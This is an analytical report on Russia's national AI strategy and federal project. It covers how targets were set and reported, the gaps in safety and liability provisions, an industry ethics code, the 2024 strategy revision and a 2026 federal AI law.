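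It is also hard to say how much of this the project caused. The passport allocates no money to raising the national publication count, because the science ministry and the Academy of Sciences were to adjust their existing programmes. The six centres received money, but researchers elsewhere might have published just as much without the project.

The figure for specialists may be a running total too. In that case about 5,500 people completed training in 2024, which is still above the target but far below 23,139.

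The project fell clearly short on only one target, the number of companies supported, where it reached 86 percent. Even this figure probably overstates how many companies it helped. The economy ministry's order lets officials count a company each time it receives support, so a start-up that went through the accelerator and then won a grant counts twice. The total also includes organisations that received money to try out AI, although the indicator's name refers to companies that develop it. The figure of 1,029 is therefore best read as a count of cases of support, and it does not measure whether anyone bought the resulting products.

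The rules for measuring the "AI community" are weaker still. The 2019 starting figure covers people who used one digital platform and took part in AI events. Later figures add everyone registered on a national AI website that the project was to build in 2021. The community's reported size could therefore grow as soon as the website opened, even if nobody new took up AI.

### Did anyone check?

The Accounting Chamber, Russia's state audit office, does not appear to have published an audit of the AI project, but it did review state support for innovation as a whole in 2019–2023. The review found duplicated measures, disproportionate funding for technology leaders and a lack of transparency, according to a summary by the investment company KAMA FLOW, *₽165.4bn on innovation and performance is 'below average'*. These findings do not prove that the AI project had the same faults, though it too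 relied on several organisations giving out separate grants.

The Chamber's auditors found that a federal project on vocational education had exceeded most of its targets by 25 percent or more, which they took as a sign that the targets were too low, as Business Magazine's *The Accounting Chamber has revealed shortcomings in the costs* (2025) reported. By the same standard, several of the AI project's targets were too low. In 2024 Russia exceeded the target for journal papers by 83 percent and the one for the h-index by 39 percent. It exceeded the target for conference papers by 23 percent, just under the auditors' threshold. The h-index was supposed to rise by only three points a year from 47 in 2021, yet the ministry already put it at 76 or 84 in 2023, depending on the database. An h-index normally changes slowly, so the planners probably started from too low a figure or used a different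 method.

The problem goes beyond this project. Yefremov and Teslenko (2025), in *Правовое регулирование оценки результативности и эффективности технологической политики*, found that Russia has no unified system for judging whether its AI policy works. Officials mostly check whether planned activities took place and pay less attention to what those activities contributed to the country's technology. The criticism has some credibility because both work at the presidential academy that trains Russian officials and wrote the article as part of its state-commissioned research.

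### Sanctions and emigration

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, little more than a year into the project. The revised strategy of 2024 acknowledges that "unilateral restrictive measures introduced by unfriendly countries" had created new challenges (TASS translation). Later that year, bne IntelliNews' *Russia's AI ambitions may hit the wall* (2024) warned that shortages of investment, equipment and personnel could hold the country back.

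The project's six main indicators would not show much of this damage. None of them measures computing power or access to advanced chips, which sanctions made harder to buy. Many IT specialists also left the country in 2022, though it is uncertain how many worked in AI. The project counted people who completed their training, whether or not they stayed in Russia.

Emigration might even have improved one indicator. Komissarova reports that satisfaction with working conditions rose from 68 percent in 2023 to 83 percent in 2024. The survey covers AI developers, businesspeople and researchers, including those who receive support from the project, as well as civil servants who work with AI and students on programmes selected by the organisers. People unhappy enough to emigrate would probably no longer be in the sample, so their departure would raise the figure.

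### New numbers for 2030

The revision Putin approved in February 2024 put numerical targets into the strategy itself. TASS reported that the market for AI services is to grow from 12 billion roubles in 2022 to at least 60 billion a year in 2030. Universities are to produce 15,500 AI graduates a year, up from about 3,000, and the share of citizens who trust AI is to rise from 55 to 80 percent.

These targets are easier to check than "significantly increased", and the government can no longer change them without the president. If universities produced only about 3,000 AI graduates in 2022, most of the 23,139 specialists reported under the project for 2024 must have come from retraining courses or earlier years, or been counted under a broader definition of an AI specialist.

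Chernyshenko said that under the revised strategy about 5,000 organisations would receive support and cheaper access to computing power, and 95 percent of companies would introduce AI, according to Interfax's *Russia to spend over 5 bln rubles to support development of AI*. Prime Minister Mishustin put state support for AI in 2024 at just over 5 billion roubles. The passport listed 7.5 billion in planned federal spending for that year, so spending may have fallen short, unless the two figures cover different things.

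The first funding cycle of the six research centres ended with the original project in 2024. The decree approving the revised strategy set a deadline of 1 July 2024 for including AI in the state's further plans, according to Werner's *Russia Updates National AI Strategy* (2024). The successor project, under Data Economy, is harder to judge than the original because its budget and yearly targets are unclear. The revised strategy's targets for 2030 are the best available measure of what the new project is supposed to achieve.

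The figure officials mention most often is AI's expected contribution to GDP. In November 2025 Putin told the AI Journey conference that the strategy set a goal of adding more than 11 trillion roubles to Russia's GDP by 2030, Nuclear Engineering International reported. Chernyshenko's office had earlier been more cautious, forecasting a total of 11.2 trillion roubles by 2030 if investment reached its maximum (*Russia's GDP to receive over $114.4 bln due to massive introduction*). It will be difficult to tell whether Russia has reached this goal, because economists would have to estimate how large the economy would have been without AI. Putin also ordered the government and regional leaders to draw up a national plan to introduce generative AI in all key industries by 2030.

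## How does the strategy treat safety and ethics?

Russia's 2019 AI strategy has no chapter on safety. About a dozen of its 59 paragraphs touch on the subject, mostly in connection with public trust or the legal conditions for introducing AI. They cover deliberate misuse fairly clearly and malfunction in general terms. They do not address the risk of people losing control of an advanced system, although creating one is among the strategy's research goals.

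### Opaque networks and strong AI

According to paragraph 8, a machine learning system needs representative, correctly labelled data to reach an unbiased result, and the workings of neural networks are extremely hard to interpret. Its stated concern about this opacity is that people trust AI less when they do not understand how it reaches its results, which may hold back its development. It does not raise the safety concern that an opaque network may have a dangerous flaw nobody can see. The Russian original adds, as another drawback of neural networks, that a person may question such results and overturn them, although many engineers would call that a safeguard.

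Paragraph 9 distinguishes weak AI, which can solve only narrow problems, from strong AI, which could think, adapt and solve varied problems as a person does. It says strong AI may have "negative consequences" because of the social and technological changes that accompany AI's development. That description would fit mass unemployment better than a system acting against its operators' wishes, since the harm would then come from the system itself.

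Paragraph 30 of the strategy directs basic research towards creating strong AI. Its priorities are algorithms modelled on collective biological systems such as a bee swarm, systems that teach themselves and adapt to new tasks, and systems that break down difficult problems on their own. These would all make AI more capable or more autonomous, but none concerns keeping it under control. The closest the strategy comes to safety research is in its definitions, where paragraph 5 lists interpretable data processing among the promising methods.

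In 2019 most researchers thought strong AI was a distant prospect, so the omission was less striking then than now. But a state that funds research towards strong AI has more reason than most states to study its dangers.

### What the principles require

Three of the principles in paragraph 19 bear on safety and ethics:

- **Human rights:** AI policy must protect the rights guaranteed by Russian and international law, including the right to work, and give people the chance to learn new skills.
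- **Security:** nobody may use AI to harm people or organisations intentionally, and those carrying out the strategy must prevent and minimise the risks of negative consequences.
- **Transparency:** AI's work must be explainable, and users must have non-discriminatory access to information about the algorithms in the products they use.

The transparency principle is difficult to reconcile with paragraph 8's claim that neural networks are extremely hard to interpret. If that claim is right, a strict reading of the principle would rule out much of modern AI, while a loose one would let a company comply by giving a short description of its product. The strategy has no standard for an adequate explanation.

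Andrei Neznamov, an executive director at Sberbank, gave the principles more weight. Stressing that the opinion was his own, he described them in *Правовые аспекты реализации национальной стратегии развития искусственного интеллекта до 2030 года* as clearly legal in character and expected them to influence later legislation. He also called himself a co-developer of the strategy, so at least two people at Sberbank, he and Gref, are linked to the text by name.

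Two later paragraphs address malfunction. Paragraph 25 calls for an "integrated security system" covering AI from creation to use. Paragraph 34 calls for common security standards, including fault tolerance, along with reference environments for testing software. Paragraph 49 says developers should be able to have their products certified but does not require it.

Paragraph 49 also contains the strategy's firmest limits on what AI may do. It would let AI systems make some decisions on their own, including in government work, but not decisions that might infringe people's rights and legitimate interests. It also excludes government functions that protect the public and the state. Read literally, the first limit would stop an AI system from refusing someone a benefit. But the paragraph does not specify who judges whether a decision might infringe someone's rights, or give the person affected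 a right to have an official review the decision.

The strategy covers ethics in less detail. Paragraph 48 calls for ethical standards but warns that "excessive regulation" might significantly slow the introduction of AI. Paragraph 49 calls for ethical rules on how people interact with AI. Paragraph 57 calls for research forecasting AI's social and ethical effects, which decision-makers must take into account.

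The duty to minimise "negative consequences" is broad enough to include losing control of an AI system. But the strategy doesn't describe that danger or call for a specific measure against it, such as a way to shut a system down.

### Who had to act, and by when?

Paragraph 56 required the government to set indicators for a list of paragraphs. Most of the safety and ethics provisions are not on that list.

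| Provision | Body named for the task | Deadline | Indicator required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated security system (25) | None | None | No |
| Common security standards (34) | None | None | No |
| Ethical rules (49) | None | None | No |
| Forecasts of social and ethical effects (57) | None | None | No |
| Protection of personal data (40) | None | 2024 | Yes |
| Regulation that guarantees public safety (51) | None | 2030 | Yes |

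The government's general duty to coordinate the strategy covered these tasks too, but no ministry or agency was responsible for any specific one. Paragraph 56 also calls for a description of risks, but only those "associated with the implementation of this Strategy", which most naturally means problems like missed targets and lack of money.

### The missing liability rules

According to Bendett, the draft leaked in the summer of 2019 called for rules on how owners, developers and suppliers of data would share responsibility for damage caused using AI. It also proposed giving citizens tools to manage their personal data. The signed text has neither provision, but it kept the draft's call for ethical rules and for standards and certification.

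The draft that Sberbank prepared included a liability clause that could have cost the bank money. The clause was later removed, and it is not known who removed it. Its presence in the bank's own draft, if anything, suggests that Sberbank did not.

A possible innocent explanation is that the drafters decided they could not settle liability in a short planning document. Neznamov wrote that Russian legal scholars had hardly studied AI regulation, and that most publications were either journalistic or confined to separate legal problems. Russia's ordinary civil law still applied, so someone injured by an AI product could sue. But the victim would have had to work out whether the owner, the developer or the data supplier was at fault, which is the problem the draft had tried to address.

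### Military use

At School 21 in May 2019, Putin described technological sovereignty in AI as a condition for the state's "security and defense capability", Defense One reported. But the signed strategy does not mention the armed forces or weapons. Its goals in paragraph 23 include national security and, in the English translation, the "rule of law", though the Russian word, *правопорядок*, is closer to "law and order". The clause on removing barriers to exports covers only civilian products.

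The strategy's ban on using AI to harm people intentionally has no exception for war, so read literally it would forbid AI weapons. The drafters can hardly have intended this, and more likely regarded military AI as outside the document's scope. Bendett had asked whether civilian work would cross over to the military, and the strategy contains nothing to prevent or regulate this.

### What the federal project paid for

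The federal project did assign some of this work. The figures below come from its passport.

| Work | Planned result, 2021–2024 | Budget (million roubles) |
|---|---|---|
| Research centres, on topics including strong AI, trusted software and ethics | Six centres | 7,304 |
| Hackathons, including on strong AI, and public lectures | 115 hackathons, 85 lectures | 985 |
| Monitoring, surveys, a web portal and an ethics forum | A forum every year | 897 |
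| Campaign to raise trust in AI | Reach of at least 32 million people | 305 |
| Technical standards | 111 standards | 242 |
| Academy of Cryptography's studies of information security | 16 studies | 100 |
| Schedule for new laws and regulations | One schedule, in 2021 | 0 |

The two lines for security studies and standards make up less than 1 percent of the project's budget. The trust campaign was to receive three times as much as the Academy of Cryptography. This fits the emphasis in paragraph 8, since a campaign can increase people's trust in AI even if AI becomes no more trustworthy.

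The comparison is a little unfair to the project, because the research centres may have spent part of their much larger budget on safety. But their required results were papers, software frameworks, lecture courses, doctoral students and industrial partners, none of them specific to safety or ethics. The Academy was to study information security and write requirements for AI in government information systems, a narrower job than the title of its work might suggest. This work helps against hackers but not against a system that does harm while working as designed. The zero for legislation does not mean much, because civil servants draft laws as part of their normal work.

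The passport also includes AI applications that affect people's rights. Ministries were to have 100 transport facilities running on systems that used biometric data by 2024. The state press agency, Rospechat, was to pilot a service that traced the origin of messages in the Russian media. The entries for these systems do not require checks against the principles in paragraph 19.

The project's "competence centre" was to report each year to the Ministry of Economic Development on the progress of AI regulation. If this was the centre that the trade press identified with Sberbank, the bank was helping the ministry monitor the regulation of its own industry.

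The ethics forum continued for as long as the project did. The *National strategy* page of the National portal in the field of AI advertised a forum in Moscow for 9 October 2024.

### Legal experiments and a voluntary code

In 2020 Russia began creating the flexible legal conditions the strategy called for. A federal law in April set up a five-year AI experiment in Moscow, and another, signed on 31 July, allowed the government to exempt companies from particular rules while they tested new technology. Driverless vehicles are a typical case, because ordinary traffic law is written for vehicles with drivers.

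On 19 August 2020 the government approved a concept for regulating AI and robotics until 2024. The concept favoured rules that encourage AI, with restrictions where the risk of harm is high. It also covered liability, which the strategy signed ten months earlier had left out. It called for more work on who should be liable for harm done by highly autonomous systems, and suggested insurance and compensation funds as ways to pay for that harm. Like the strategy, the concept was a planning document, and it did not itself create a right to compensation. A 2024 amendment to the law on experiments required participating companies to insure themselves against harm to other people, but only within those experiments.

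The ethical rules came from industry. On 26 October 2021, the AI Alliance's members, including Sberbank and Yandex, signed a code of ethics that the Alliance had developed with government bodies. The code applies only to civilian AI. Under it, people and organisations remain responsible for the consequences of AI, and developers should not leave moral choices to AI.

The code also covers the threats strong AI may pose, which the strategy omits. It recommends that developers work together to identify how strong AI might be built and to prevent these threats, and it calls for state control over the use of strong AI. However, companies join voluntarily and face no legal penalty for breaking the code, and their commitment to prevent threats will do little if nobody can inspect their work.

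### Catching up, or leaving it to the companies?

The case for light rules was reasonable in 2019 because Russia's AI industry was weak. Neznamov found it understandable to rely on planning documents when the country had almost no law specific to AI, and he cited China and France as classic examples of the same approach. Lawmakers might also have soon had to rewrite any strict rules, because chatbots later changed the industry.

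The alternative reading is that the state left safety to voluntary promises by the companies that stood to profit. Sberbank helped write the strategy, then signed a code it had also helped develop through the Alliance. This does not prove bad faith, and companies often know more than officials about how their systems fail. But the arrangement left companies to judge whether they had kept their own promises.

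The government's desire to catch up in AI explains the lack of strict rules better than it explains the lack of basic oversight. The government set targets for hackathons and for the reach of an advertising campaign, but it did not name an agency to collect accident reports or add a safety indicator to the federal project. Neither step would have slowed developers much.

### The 2024 revision

Putin announced the revision at an AI conference in November 2023. He emphasised research into generative AI and large language models, a tenfold increase in supercomputer capacity and training more developers, but not safety, according to Interfax's *Putin to endorse AI development strategy shortly*.

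The text he approved in February 2024 nevertheless has more on safety than the original. DataGuidance's *Russia* summary lists rules for assessing risk and a longer set of principles for regulation:

- security
- a humanistic approach
- respect for human autonomy and free will
- non-discrimination
- regulation in proportion to risk
- responsibility
- qualified expert assessment

The revision also promotes "trusted" AI in public bodies. It defines trusted AI as technology that meets security standards and rules out harm to people, society and the state, which is a very demanding test if taken literally.

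Risk assessment is the most useful addition because it could help officials focus on the systems most likely to do harm. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Amendments to the National Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence* classifies the revision as a "design requirement", but this overstates its force, since developers would not have to assess risks until a law or regulation required it.

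### The 2026 law

Russia passed its first federal law on supporting AI development in July 2026. The bill had changed considerably by June. BFM.ru's *«Многие опасения бизнеса были услышаны»* ("Many of business's concerns were heard", 2026) described the new version as much softer and focused on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which developers build other products. This supports the view that companies strongly influenced the rules, but it does not show that the changes made AI less safe.

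The bill then became law in about a month. The government submitted it on 25 June, according to Vedomosti's *Правительство внесло в Госдуму законопроект о поддержке развития ИИ* (2026). The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed it on 8 July and the upper house approved it on 17 July, according to Vesti's *Путин подписал закон, закладывающий правовую основу для развития ИИ в России* (2026). Putin signed it on 26 July, and most of it took effect on 1 September.

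The bill defined a large foundation model as one that has at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and can do many different tasks at a human level or better. The Moskva news agency's *Госдума одобрила законопроект о поддержке развития ИИ* (2026) gives this definition from the first reading and names the Ministry of Digital Development as the authorised body for AI. The threshold is low, since the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 already had 1.5 billion parameters in 2019. Unlike the strategy, the bill explicitly mentioned defence, but only to allow separate rules for it and for other fields, including state security, policing and public administration.

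The law creates two categories of favoured model. "Sovereign" models may use only Russian components, while "national" ones may include open foreign components. Goncharuk (2026) reported in Rossiyskaya Gazeta that both must comply with the law and with "traditional spiritual and moral values", an official list that includes patriotism and the strong family. The values requirement could affect what a chatbot tells users about family life or Russian history, but it has little to do with whether the model could help someone build a weapon or could escape its operators' control.

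The law's stated aims include the security of individuals and society, as well as faster development and technological independence, according to Govorit Moskva's *Президент России подписал базовый закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026). But the parliament's summary, *Принят закон о развитии технологий искусственного интеллекта в России* (2026), focuses on definitions, official powers, processing data inside Russia and support for developers. It does not mention compulsory safety tests or rules on who pays for damage.

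The Duma's speaker, Vyacheslav Volodin, called the bill a framework law, which the government would have to fill in with more detailed regulations. Any binding safety duties would most likely appear in those regulations, and under the bill the Ministry of Digital Development would be the obvious body to enforce them. Volodin also said that the Duma must return to the main provisions before the end of 2026.
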